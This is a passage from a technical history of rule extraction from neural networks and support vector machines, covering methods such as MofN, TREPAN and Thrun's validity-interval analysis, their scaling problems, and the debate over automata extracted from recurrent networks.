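| Affine | Two-layer network (2003) | 1.1% |
| Affine | LeNet5, a convolutional network | 0.8% |
| Affine | Boosted LeNet4, a combination of convolutional networks | 0.7% |
| Affine | Virtual support vector machine | 0.6% |
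| Affine | Convolutional network (2003) | 0.6% |
| Affine and line thickness | Tangent distance, a method that compares images directly | 1.1% |
| Elastic | Two-layer network (2003), squared error | 0.9% |
| Elastic | Two-layer network (2003), cross-entropy | 0.7% |
| Elastic | Convolutional network (2003) | 0.4% |

The support vector machine misclassified 1.4 per cent of the 10,000 digits and the 1998 two-layer network 1.6 per cent, a difference of 20 digits. If the two models made their mistakes independently, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The 2003 two-layer network, with the same type of distortion, did better than both. The virtual support vector machine, which trains a second time on distorted copies of its own support vectors, had an error rate of 0.6 per cent, the same as the convolutional network with affine distortions. The convolutional network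 reached 0.4 per cent only with elastic distortions, which no support vector machine in the table had, so the table cannot show which type of model was better.

The comparison is uneven in other ways. Simard and colleagues took the figures for the support vector machines and the older networks from other papers, and ran their own networks on hardware about 30 times faster than was available eight years earlier. Still, the results do not suggest that networks as a class were less accurate. Simard and colleagues say that standard networks do about as well as other methods that treat an image as a plain list of numbers. Diederich, who worked on support vector machines, thought that a well-designed network could match them on data with few features.

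The accuracy gap was small even for plain two-layer networks, the kind most like those researchers had interpreted. According to Simard and colleagues, research slowed because people thought that training a network well required "arcane black magic", and engineers avoided convolutional networks because they were complicated to program. A support vector machine still needed a suitable kernel and a setting for how heavily to penalise errors, but its training could not get stuck in a poor solution. Ease of use therefore explains the change better than accuracy does, at least for digit recognition, the only task with these figures.

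### Extracting rules from support vector machines

Researchers still had reason to interpret models after the change, because a support vector machine's list of αs explains a decision no better than a network's list of weights. Joachim Diederich, who had co-written the 1995 survey of rule extraction from networks, was publishing on support vector machines ten years later. In 2005 he and Barakat introduced a pedagogical procedure, which trains the machine on part of the data, gives it the remaining cases without their labels and records its answers. A decision-tree program then learns from those cases and answers, and the tree supplies the rules. These steps don't depend on what is inside the machine, so the approach carried over from networks almost unchanged. Diederich called the approach "trivial", especially for data with few features, and complained that most studies tested extraction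 on such data. Support vector machines, however, were most useful for text, speech and images, where a case may have thousands of features.

Diederich's own example shows how much harder those cases are. He and several colleagues trained support vector machines to classify 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf by author, topic and emotional content. A clustering program had supplied the emotion categories, which included "confident" and "regret". The machines used up to 6,484 word stems, but the decision-tree program that produced the rules could not handle so many efficiently and received only the 200 most common. For one emotion, its short rules assigned an article to the category if the stem "estat" was frequent enough and either "suppli" or "close" was too. None of the rules contained a word for an emotion, and almost every "estat" came from "real estate", at a time when Dubai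 was in a construction boom.

Diederich considered two explanations. The machine might have learned to recognise a topic instead of an emotion, in which case the rules had revealed a real fault. Or the important words might have been among the thousands that the tree never received. Measuring fidelity would have helped to decide between these, but he lists it as not tested. The rules were also based on very little evidence, since only 8 of the 120 articles used for extraction belonged to the category. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on cases left out of its training, the tree was wrong 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for always answering "no".

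As a check, Diederich trained a neural network on the same data and measured how strongly each word affected its output. "Real" and "estat" were among the top five. This suggests that the words predict the category in these articles, but it can't show that the support vector machine relied on them.

According to Diederich, most studies of support vector machines at the time were decompositional rather than pedagogical, which is surprising for a model without learned hidden units. The term had widened to cover methods that use whatever parts the machine has. For example, Núñez, Angulo and Catala used clustering in 2002 to find regions of the decision space they could translate into rules. *Quo Vadis?* (Diederich, Tickle and Geva, 2010) also cites a 2005 method for linear support vector machines, which have a single weight for each input.

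Support vector machines had no hidden units, so analysts could not use the original decompositional strategy, which starts from those units, or prune them or cluster their activations. An analyst could describe a support vector machine that computes XOR as answering yes when its inputs differ, but could not find OR and AND in it. Theoretical results on the difficulty of extracting rules from networks did not carry over, because they depend on how many layers a network has or on properties of its training procedure. In 2008 Diederich knew of no systematic study of how the computation needed for rule extraction grows for support vector machines.

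## Why extracting rules from feedforward networks scaled badly

The scaling problem appeared in one of the earliest methods for extracting rules from feedforward networks. In their 1988 medical system, Saito and Nakano limited each rule to at most four conditions to keep the search short. According to Towell and Shavlik, the method still produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. Faster computers shorten the search but don't reduce the number of rules, which can be too many for anyone to read.

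### Subset search

The simplest decompositional method takes one hidden or output unit at a time and looks for every set of input conditions that turns the unit on regardless of the remaining inputs. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit A with four inputs, where B, C and D have equal positive weights and E has a negative weight of the same size. If the weights are 6, 6, 6 and −6 and the threshold is 9, two conditions are never enough, since B and C together contribute 12 but E can reduce the total to 6. Three are enough if B, C and D are all on, or if any two of them are on and E is off. The search finds these four rules with three conditions each. It also finds a rule with all four conditions, which it deletes because the shorter rules cover it.

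A unit with k inputs has 2ᵏ subsets of inputs to try. A unit with 10 inputs has 1,024, but one with 50 has about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to try at a million a second. The promoter network had 228 input units, four for each of 57 positions in the DNA. In their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik called the complete search "impossible to implement".

All the published versions therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule, which would still leave about 100 million sets of four for a unit that read all the promoter inputs, and misses any rule that needs more than four. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead in SUBSET, a version they built to compare with their main method. For each unit, SUBSET collects a fixed number of sets of positive weights that exceed the threshold. It then finds the sets of negative weights large enough to cancel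 each positive set, and writes a rule that holds when the positive set is on and no cancelling set is.

With limits chosen to keep the output manageable, SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter task. For splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a gene's sequence, it produced 364 rules with 1,072 conditions. The rules agreed with the networks on 87 per cent of the training examples for promoters and 86 per cent for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik say that a closer match would generally need many more rules.

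Finding one rule for one unit is easy. An algorithm can rank the inputs by the size of their weights and fix them one at a time, each in the setting that favours turning the unit on, until the total exceeds the threshold whatever the other inputs are. Listing all the rules is slow because there can be so many. A unit that turns on when at least 10 of its 20 equally weighted inputs are on needs 184,756 if-then rules, one for each choice of ten inputs. Every rule is necessary, because no other rule covers the case in which exactly those ten inputs are on. Shortening the list therefore requires a different kind of rule rather than a better search.

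### Grouping the weights

The single M-of-N rule "at least 10 of these 20" replaces all 184,756 rules. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's lists often contained groups of rules that were equivalent to one M-of-N rule. For example, the four rules for unit A amount to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Their method, MofN, looks for such groups directly.

MofN clusters each unit's incoming weights by merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other, then replaces each weight with its group's average. It deletes groups that cannot affect whether the unit's total input passes its threshold. It also runs the training examples through the network with each group's input set to zero in turn, and deletes groups that never make a difference. These changes can alter when a unit turns on, so MofN readjusts the biases by backpropagation while keeping the weights fixed. Each unit is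 then a threshold and a few weighted counts, which MofN simplifies where it can.

In one of their examples, a unit is on if the following total exceeds 10:

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z)

The program rewrites this as three rules: two of {B, C, D, E}; one of {B, C, D, E} and two of {X, Y, Z}; or all of X, Y and Z. The same unit would take 19 ordinary if-then rules. If a unit needs more than five rules even in M-of-N form, the program leaves it as a weighted sum.

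Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. On the promoter task, the extracted rules were significantly more accurate on new cases than those from every other rule-producing program in the comparison, including C4.5, which builds decision trees directly from data. On splice junctions, however, C4.5 was as accurate as the networks and the extracted rules.

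The MofN rules agreed with the networks on 99 per cent of the promoter training examples and 93 per cent of the splice-junction ones. But when a network was wrong, the rules gave the same answer only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for splice junctions. These last two rates probably rest on few cases, since trained networks make few mistakes on their training examples. The promoter figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the overall agreement of 99 per cent is higher than the agreement on either correct answers (98 per cent) or wrong ones. Still, the rules would have been little help to someone trying to find out why a network had gone wrong.

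Towell and Shavlik found the set of nine promoter rules murky, partly because five of them remained weighted sums. A unit in that form has fewer and tidier weights than before, but readers still have to do arithmetic to know what it does. The method also depended on the DNA tasks suiting it. Towell and Shavlik pointed out that a promoter may work when enough chemical bonds form at several possible sites, which is naturally an M-of-N condition. They called for tests on other kinds of problem.

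The method's dependence on a starting set of written rules was a larger limitation, because the rules that made a network readable could also stop it from learning. Towell and Shavlik tested the method on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tasks for comparing learning programs. The second problem is to recognise cases in which exactly two of six features have a particular value. Stating this takes 15 if-then rules with six conditions each, or one line in M-of-N form (at least two, and not at least three). They started networks from 15 altered versions of the correct rule. With seven of these versions, the network could not learn even its training examples, although an ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47 per cent of all possible cases.

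### Weight templates

Mozer, who had earlier worked on pruning, took another approach to the number of possible rules with Alexander in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. They compared a unit's weights with those of a perfect M-of-N unit, which they called a template. If inputs are −1 for off and +1 for on, the template has a weight of p for each listed condition, −p for each negated one and 0 for every other input, with a bias of (1 + N − 2M)p. For each template, a formula gives the value of p that brings it closest to the real weights, and the closest template becomes the rule.

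Suppose a unit has weights of 4.1, −3.8 and 0.2 and a bias of −4.0. The template for "the first input is on and the second is off" has weights p, −p and 0 and a bias of −p. The best p is (4.1 + 3.8 + 4.0)/3, or about 3.97, and the squared distance between template and unit is then 0.2 per cent of the unit's squared length. For the template that also requires the third input to be on, the figure is 22 per cent. The first template therefore fits much better, and its p is large enough for the unit's output to be close to fully on or off. A small p would suggest that the unit doesn't behave like a rule.

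Trying every template would be as impractical as trying every subset, since a unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 possible M-of-N expressions and one with 20 has over 46 billion. But Alexander proved that for each choice of M and N, only the template that uses the N largest weights with their own signs can be the closest. The sign of the bias rules out about half of the remaining combinations, leaving 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20, so the count grows quadratically. Rules that combine an M-of-N condition with an extra "and" or "or" need 150 templates for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20, which is roughly cubic growth. These reductions depend on coding the inputs as −1 and +1, because inputs of 0 and 1 require many more templates.

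Alexander and Mozer's rules were short. For the second MONK's problem, a network with two hidden units gave a rule of "at least two" for one unit and "at least three" for the other, and the output unit turned on when the first was on and the second was off. A single rule identified Democrats in the US Congress from either their vote on freezing doctors' fees or at least five of six other votes. It was right on 95.9 per cent of new cases, against 95.7 per cent for the network. For diagnosing breast tumours, the rules were right 95.2 per cent of the time and the network 95.8 per cent. On promoters, however, a single rule that required five matches from a dozen or so listed positions was right 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.2 per cent for the network. Alexander and Mozer thought the simplicity of the rule justified this loss of accuracy, although Towell and Shavlik had reported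 93 to 96 per cent on the task.

Neither the promoter rule nor the voting rule includes a hidden unit, which suggests that these networks had none. The breast-cancer network had three hidden units, two of which appeared in the rules. In several tests Alexander and Mozer also added penalties during training that pushed weights towards zero or activations towards fully on or off. Their method needed little computation to search for one unit's rule, but a large network would still have produced a rule for each unit, and a reader would have had to chain them together.

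### Proving rules about the whole network

MofN and the templates both assume that a hidden unit is either on or off and that its state means something on its own. Thrun argued in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that this assumption excludes most networks, because people rarely build networks with rule extraction in mind. He warned that forcing each unit to stand for something clear might suppress the distributed representations that many researchers credited for networks' ability to generalise.

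His alternative, validity-interval analysis, tests a rule against the whole network by looking for a contradiction. For example, a unit might have three inputs, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 4 and a bias of −6, and the proposed rule might be "if the first two inputs are at least 0.8, the unit's output is above 0.5". The test starts by assuming that the output is 0.5 or less, which requires the weighted inputs plus the bias to total zero or less. But the first two inputs contribute at least 6.4 and the third cannot contribute a negative amount, so the total after adding the bias is at least 0.4. This contradiction proves the rule for every value of the third input, including the intermediate values that the on-or-off methods cannot handle.

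In a network with hidden layers, the analysis assigns a range to every unit and passes the ranges through the network in both directions. Going forward, it uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under given limits, to work out how high or low each unit's total can go. Going backward, it works out what the earlier units' activations must be for later units to stay within their ranges. The ranges can only shrink or stay the same. If the analysis reaches a contradiction, the network cannot break the rule.

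To find rules, Thrun's program starts from a single case, for which the network's answer is known, and widens the range of each input a little at a time for as long as it can still prove the rule. He tested it on a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm mounted on a table. The rules had to separate safe settings of the arm's five joints from settings in which the arm would hit the table. One rule limited just two joints and covered 17.1 per cent of all settings, but such general rules soon ran out. The first 10 rules covered 30.2 per cent of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8 per cent and the first 1,000 covered 61.6 per cent. After 10,000 rules, 15.6 per cent was still uncovered. (Thrun's text says that 11 rules were enough for half the space, which conflicts with these figures from his own table.)

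The robot arm experiment produced too many rules, even though finding them was practical. Thrun describes the analysis as reasonably fast in his experiments, despite the many linear programs it has to solve, and every rule it produced was provably correct. Yet a network with five hidden units needed more than 10,000 rules. Each rule sets limits on each joint separately, so it describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved. Filling a curved region with boxes takes more and smaller boxes near the boundary, and no finite number fills it completely. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

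The method can also miss true rules. It analyzes each layer of weights separately, so it doesn't track which combinations of hidden activations can occur. Its ranges can then stay too wide, and it fails to find a contradiction that exists.

### How hard is it to check a rule?

By 1996 theorists were studying how difficult rule extraction is. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) examined the computation needed to extract rules from a network and to learn about it from its outputs.

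Checking even a simple rule about a feedforward network can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A network can be built to compute a logical formula made of clauses, such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D). It has one hidden unit per clause, with a weight of 10 for each plain variable, −10 for each negated one, and a bias that makes the total −5 when the clause is false and at least 5 otherwise. For the first clause, the weights are 10, 10 and −10 and the bias is 5. The output unit turns on only when all the hidden units are on. The rule "this network never answers yes" is then correct exactly when no assignment of true or false to the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether any assignment does so, for clauses of three variables, is 3-SAT. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the formula,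 and most computer scientists believe that no method can do better.

Checking a single rule, let alone searching for rules, can therefore be intractable for a network with one hidden layer. For one unit without a hidden layer, the check takes one sum, with every input the rule doesn't mention at its least favourable setting. This difference explains why decompositional methods worked unit by unit. Anyone who wants rules about the whole network has to accept slow proofs, incomplete proofs like Thrun's, or no proof at all. However, the construction concerns the worst case, and a network trained on real data may be much easier to check than one built to encode a hard formula.

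In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm examines the complexity of checking whether a set of rules applies to a given network, whether the rules contradict one another, and whether they give an answer for every input. These checks differ in difficulty even for plain if-then rules with yes-or-no conditions. Finding contradictions is easy because the rules can be compared two at a time. Checking for gaps is as hard as 3-SAT, since a gap is an input that satisfies none of the rules. Even a set of rules short enough to read can therefore be hard to certify as complete.

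### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN avoids the difficulty by sampling the network's behaviour instead of proving anything about it. It is a pedagogical method, so its procedure does not depend on the number of hidden units or how they encode information.

TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's predictions. It then grows a decision tree from a single node that contains all the examples. At each step it expands the node where the tree's fidelity to the network could increase most. It estimates this by multiplying the share of cases that reach the node by the share of those cases on which the tree's prediction differs from the network's. If a node receives 10 per cent of cases and the predictions differ on half of them, it scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before a node that receives 40 per cent of cases and has different predictions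 on a tenth of them (0.04).

An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples because every split divides the training data further. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating new cases that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node and labelling each with the network's answer. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 cases before every split. It picks the best test on a single feature, then tries to improve it by adding conditions, so that "a or b" may become "two of a, b and c". A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is 95 per cent confident that the network gives the same answer for at least 95 per cent of the cases reaching it. The tree may have no more than 15 tests.

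The computation is modest, with no subsets to list or linear programs to solve. Fifteen tests need at least 15,000 answers from the network, and each answer takes one pass through its weights, so a network with ten times as many weights takes about ten times as long.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The table gives accuracy and fidelity as percentages of new cases.

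| Task | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 57 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 15 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

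TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The protein-coding result is the most impressive, because TREPAN's tree did better with 10 tests than C4.5's did with 155. A TREPAN test can list several conditions, but its tree still used 36 conditions in all, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

Fidelity was lower on the two tasks with more features. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on one new case in seven. The task has only two possible answers, so one of them was right whenever they disagreed, and the accuracy figures show how often each was right. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of cases. The tree repeated only about 40 per cent of these mistakes and was right on the rest. MofN's rules also repeated only a minority of the network's mistakes.

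TREPAN made extraction much faster, but it did not show that large networks can be described briefly. The trees were small partly because Craven and Shavlik had capped their size, and they acknowledged that in some domains a tree might have to be very large to follow a network closely. They left the choice between fidelity and readability to the user. Thrun's earlier method kept the rules exact but produced 10,000 of them.

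Another weakness is that TREPAN models each feature's distribution separately when it generates new cases, so they can combine values that rarely occur together. Members of Congress, for example, mostly vote with their party, but apart from the tests already on the path, TREPAN would draw each vote independently and produce many members who side with each party about half the time. Some of the tree may then describe how the network classifies voting records unlike those of any real member.

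Craven and Shavlik claimed that TREPAN scaled to large networks. Their networks had at most 40 hidden units, and cross-validation could select a network with no hidden units. If they coded DNA with four inputs per position, as Towell and Shavlik did, their largest possible promoter network had about 9,200 weights, three times as many as the earlier promoter network but less than a third as many as Elman's. TREPAN's computation grows slowly with network size, so it would probably have run on a much bigger network, but they demonstrated it only on small ones.

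TREPAN was faster but did not analyze hidden units. Subset search and MofN described what each hidden unit responded to, and MofN also named each unit using the written rules. TREPAN would produce much the same tree for any two networks that gave the same answers, even if their hidden units had nothing in common.

### Did growing networks defeat rule extraction?

Mueller and colleagues attribute the decline of rule extraction to network size. In their history, the method stayed popular through the 1990s and early 2000s, but larger networks encoded more rules, and beyond a certain size the extracted rules and trees were no longer easy to interpret. They say this led to the rise of visualisation in the 2000s. In their account, a second stage came after 2012, when researchers began to share much larger pretrained networks, and the old methods became intractable or gave results that were difficult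 to interpret.

The networks in the papers by Towell, Thrun, Alexander and Craven were far smaller than a network with several layers and many thousands of hidden units. Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were designed for networks with three hidden layers or fewer.

The first stage fits the evidence less well. Networks too big for unit-by-unit extraction, such as Elman's, already existed when the work began, and Towell, Shavlik and Thrun worked with smaller ones over the next few years. The handwriting network that Simard and colleagues described in 2003 had only two and a half times as many hidden units as the largest network Craven and Shavlik allowed in 1995. Networks also did not grow sharply just before new methods became scarce in 2002. In 1988, Saito and Nakano had already found more rules than anyone could use.

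Size is also an imperfect guide to the number of rules, which depends on the function the network computes and the kind of rule used to describe it. A single unit with 20 inputs can need 184,756 if-then rules, while a network with thousands of hidden units may have learned something that fits in one line. Decompositional methods do depend on size, since they produce at least one rule for each unit they keep. Size affects pedagogical methods only through the time it takes to compute the network's outputs, so the growth of networks should have affected them least. Yet new methods of every kind became scarce after 2001.

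Network size alone doesn't explain the later history of rule extraction. New papers became more frequent again after 2015, when networks were far larger than in the 1990s. The larger networks seem to have given researchers a reason to try again.

A weaker but more convincing argument is that poor scaling could have limited the audience for rule extraction well before networks grew. Extraction already worked poorly on the larger networks of the early 1990s, so researchers mostly demonstrated it on small ones, where its benefits were smallest. C4.5 matched the networks on splice junctions, and some of Alexander and Mozer's networks apparently had no hidden units to explain. Anyone with a digit recogniser or a speech system would have found little of use in these papers. However, this argument doesn't explain the timing of the decline.

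Newer methods had the same scaling problems. CRED fits decision trees to a network's hidden and output units, and DeepRED extends this to many layers and prunes unimportant inputs. REM-D uses a newer tree-growing program and merges the rules as it goes. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, the running time of DeepRED and REM-D grows exponentially with the depth of the network and the size of the training set, and ECLAIRE was an attempt to avoid this. They also doubt the assumption of all decompositional methods that single hidden units correspond to meaningful concepts, for much the same reason as Thrun. For deep networks they recommend methods that, like TREPAN, need only the network's outputs, but they warn that the resulting explanation is approximate and may be incomplete or inaccurate.

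## Whether automata extracted from recurrent networks were real

Size was less of a problem for rules extracted from recurrent networks, because a finite automaton with four or ten states can describe a network's answers to strings of any length. Several researchers extracted such automata in the early 1990s. In 1993 John Kolen, then at Ohio State University, argued that the automata could be products of the extraction procedure rather than properties of the networks.

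### From a trained network to an automaton

A regular language is the set of strings that some finite automaton accepts, meaning those it finishes reading in a state marked "accept". In 1992 Giles, Miller and colleagues reported in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* that they had trained recurrent networks to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s belongs to such a language.

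Their networks had a few state units, which are hidden units whose activations feed back into the network at the next step. Each weight multiplied the product of a state unit's activation and an input unit's activation. Only one input unit was on at a time, so the network in effect had a separate set of weights for each symbol, much as an automaton has a separate arrow for each symbol leaving each state. After the last symbol, one state unit gave the answer. Training started with a small part of the training set and then added strings the network still got wrong, ten at a time.

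The extraction procedure goes as follows:

1. Divide the range of each state unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N state units, this cuts the space of possible activations into qᴺ cells.
2. Take the network's initial activations. Their cell becomes the start state of the automaton.
3. Feed the network each symbol from those activations and see which cell the new activations fall into. A cell that the search has not met before becomes a new state. Either way, draw an arrow for that symbol from the old state to the state it leads to.
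4. Repeat step 3 for every new state, using the activations with which the search first reached it, until no symbol leads to a new cell.
5. Merge the states that would give the same answers whatever symbols came next, using a standard minimisation algorithm.

The choice of q can change the result, as it does for the following network with one state unit. The unit's activation s starts at 0. A 1 sets it to 0.9, and a 0 changes it to the sigmoid of 4s − 2.6. The network accepts a string if the activation ends above 0.5. Successive 0s after a 1 take the activation from 0.9 to 0.73, 0.58 and 0.43, so the network accepts exactly those strings with a 1 among their last three symbols.

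With q = 2, the search starts in the lower cell, and a 1 moves it to the upper cell. A 0 then leads from 0.9 to 0.73, still in the upper cell, so the search records a loop and stops. The resulting automaton has two states and accepts every string that contains a 1, including 1000, which the network rejects. With q = 3, 4 or 5, minimisation gives the same wrong automaton. With q = 6, the search reaches six cells, which minimisation reduces to the correct four states.

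Giles and colleagues recommended trying several values of q on several networks and choosing the automaton that was smallest and turned up most often. Someone who tried only q = 2 to 5 on the one-unit network would choose the wrong automaton by this rule. Checking the automaton against the training strings would probably expose the mistake. According to Jacobsson's doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), the group suggested raising q from 2 until the automaton agreed with the training set.

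### What Giles and colleagues found

For their main test, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, which they did not look at. They trained two networks with six state units and two with ten on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of the four networks learned the training strings. The successful six-unit network yielded the same ten-state automaton at q = 2, 3 and 4, and so did one of the ten-unit networks at q = 2. The other settings each gave a different automaton, usually with more than 100 states. The researchers guessed the ten-state automaton, then looked at the original and found they were right.

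They cite an estimate that about 3 × 10¹⁷ different automata of that size exist, so luck cannot explain the match. The result is good evidence that the method can recover an unknown grammar, but weaker evidence about the networks. The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 per cent, and the automaton disagrees with them on those strings because it classifies them correctly. In the terms used for rules from feedforward networks, the automaton had perfect accuracy but imperfect fidelity.

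In another experiment, Giles and colleagues trained a network with four state units to reject any string with three 0s in a row, a task that takes four states. (They write "more than three", which would take five.) They extracted automata throughout training. The number of states was small at first, then rose, and finally fell to four for every q they tried. At the same conference, Watrous and Kuhn presented *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, in which they recorded a network's states as it processed strings instead of searching for them.

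The number of possible cells grows exponentially with the number of state units. At q = 2, three units give 8 cells, ten give 1,024 and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The search stores only the cells it reaches, usually a small fraction of the total, but it runs the network one step for each symbol in each of those cells, so large vocabularies slow it down. It may also spend much of its time on sequences that never occur in real data. Jacobsson notes that most of the networks studied were small. Even so, the algorithm of Giles and colleagues became the most widely used of its kind. Giles was still studying rule extraction 25 years later, with Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017).

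### Kolen's objection

In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Kolen pointed out in *Fool's Gold* that the extraction methods ignore this definition and group activations by their position in activation space. In the one-unit network, 0.9 and 0.73 fall in the same cell when q = 2, but after two more 0s the network accepts if it started from 0.9 and rejects if it started from 0.73.

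Smaller cells solved that problem, but they do not always help. In one of Kolen's examples, a number doubles at every step and drops its whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. The output is A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. Two starting numbers that differ by 0.001 differ by 0.002 after one step and by about a half after nine. However small the cells are, numbers from the same cell will eventually give different outputs, so the rule will look random to anyone who can see only the cells, even though it contains no randomness.

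Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave this way. His example has three state units and no input, and it outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is below zero. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, the output was B for all of them. At the seventh step the points first fell on both sides of the boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. The weights are small whole numbers, so Kolen evidently chose them himself. The example therefore proves that such networks exist, but it is no evidence that training often produces them.

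His other argument concerns the type of machine that an observer would infer. In his example, an observer looks at regular intervals at a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between looks, the dot spends three or four looks on each side, giving sequences such as rrrrllll, rrrllll and rrrrlll. Kolen calls each run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. At any speed, the two runs in a sentence differ in length by at most one.

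He then collects the sentences from wheels of every speed. No finite automaton can recognise the resulting language, because it would have to keep count of the r's it had read, and that number has no limit. A machine with a stack, a memory in which only the last item stored can be accessed, can recognise it by storing an item for every r and removing one for every l. The language is therefore context-free, one class above the regular languages.

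Now suppose the observer divides the circle into three equal regions, r, c and l. At 50 degrees per look, the dot spends two or three looks in each, and a sentence might be rrrccll. All three runs in a sentence have nearly the same length. A stack is no longer enough, because checking the c's against the r's empties it before the l's begin. The language is context-sensitive, which is a higher class still. The wheels are the same as before, so the change in class comes from the observer's choice of regions. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines whether a system counts as equivalent to a finite automaton.

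However, the wheel example produces the higher classes only when Kolen pools wheels of every speed. At any one speed, the dot produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences. A trained network has one fixed set of weights, so it is more like a single wheel. Jacobsson also reports a comment by Peter Tiňo, who developed several extraction methods, that Kolen's argument divides up time as well as space. The networks in question already run in separate steps.

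Kolen conceded that the network's actual dynamics may not matter if an engineer extracts an automaton and then throws the network away. He still doubted that networks were needed to learn regular languages, since efficient algorithms already existed. The one he cites learns by asking questions about strings and receiving counterexamples. Giles and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete for a learner with only a fixed sample of strings, so that algorithm does not settle whether networks are needed.

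### The replies

One response was to build networks with discrete states. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth used a step function to make the state discrete, and Das and Mozer clustered the states during training. Das and Mozer assumed that the network's true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights add noise to it. Discrete states make the automata extracted from these networks more trustworthy, but they don't help with ordinary networks.

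*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995, revised 1996) summarises a result about ordinary networks that Casey proved in 1996. If a network robustly models a finite automaton, the method of Giles and colleagues will extract that automaton, provided the cells are small enough. "Robustly" means, roughly, that small disturbances to the state do not change the behaviour. For example, if each 0 changes a unit's activation from s to the sigmoid of 8s − 4, an activation near 0.98 stays there, and an error of 0.01 shrinks to less than 0.002 in one step. In Kolen's doubling example, the same error would grow to 0.02.

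Casey's proof shows that extraction is sound in principle for one class of networks, but it does not show whether a particular trained network belongs to that class.

Blair and Pollack proposed a practical test. They first divide the activations a network can reach into an accept region and a reject region. If a symbol takes some activations in a region to one region and the rest to another, they split the region, and they repeat this until no more splits are needed. The regions therefore depend on what the network will do next, as Kolen's definition of a state requires. Blair and Pollack proved that if every symbol leads from each region to exactly one region, the automaton whose states are these regions describes the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

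A computer has to do this on a grid of points, where the splitting always ends, so they ran it on two grids, 200 by 200 and 500 by 500. A regular network should give about the same number of states on both grids, and a non-regular one should give many more on the finer grid. They trained networks with two state units on seven small sets of strings that Tomita had published in 1982. The table gives the size of the largest automaton on each grid, next to the smallest one Tomita had found by exhaustive search.

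| Tomita's set | Tomita's automaton | States, 200 × 200 | States, 500 × 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4, when first learned | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, when first learned | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

The networks for sets 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 passes through the training strings. All seven networks had learned their strings correctly, so learning the strings does not show that a network works like an automaton. Blair and Pollack also tracked the network for set 4 as it changed. After 371 passes it was non-regular, with 2,564 states on the finer grid. One more pass changed its weights by only 0.004 in total, and the procedure then stopped at exactly Tomita's four states.

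The activations of the network for set 5 look like scattered points with no clusters, yet the finer grid gave an automaton of only seven states, so judging by eye can mislead. Blair and Pollack call their test strong evidence but not proof, and they did not expect it to be efficient for networks with many more units. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, confirm that recurrent networks can represent the states of an automaton as regions but can also learn languages that no finite automaton can process.

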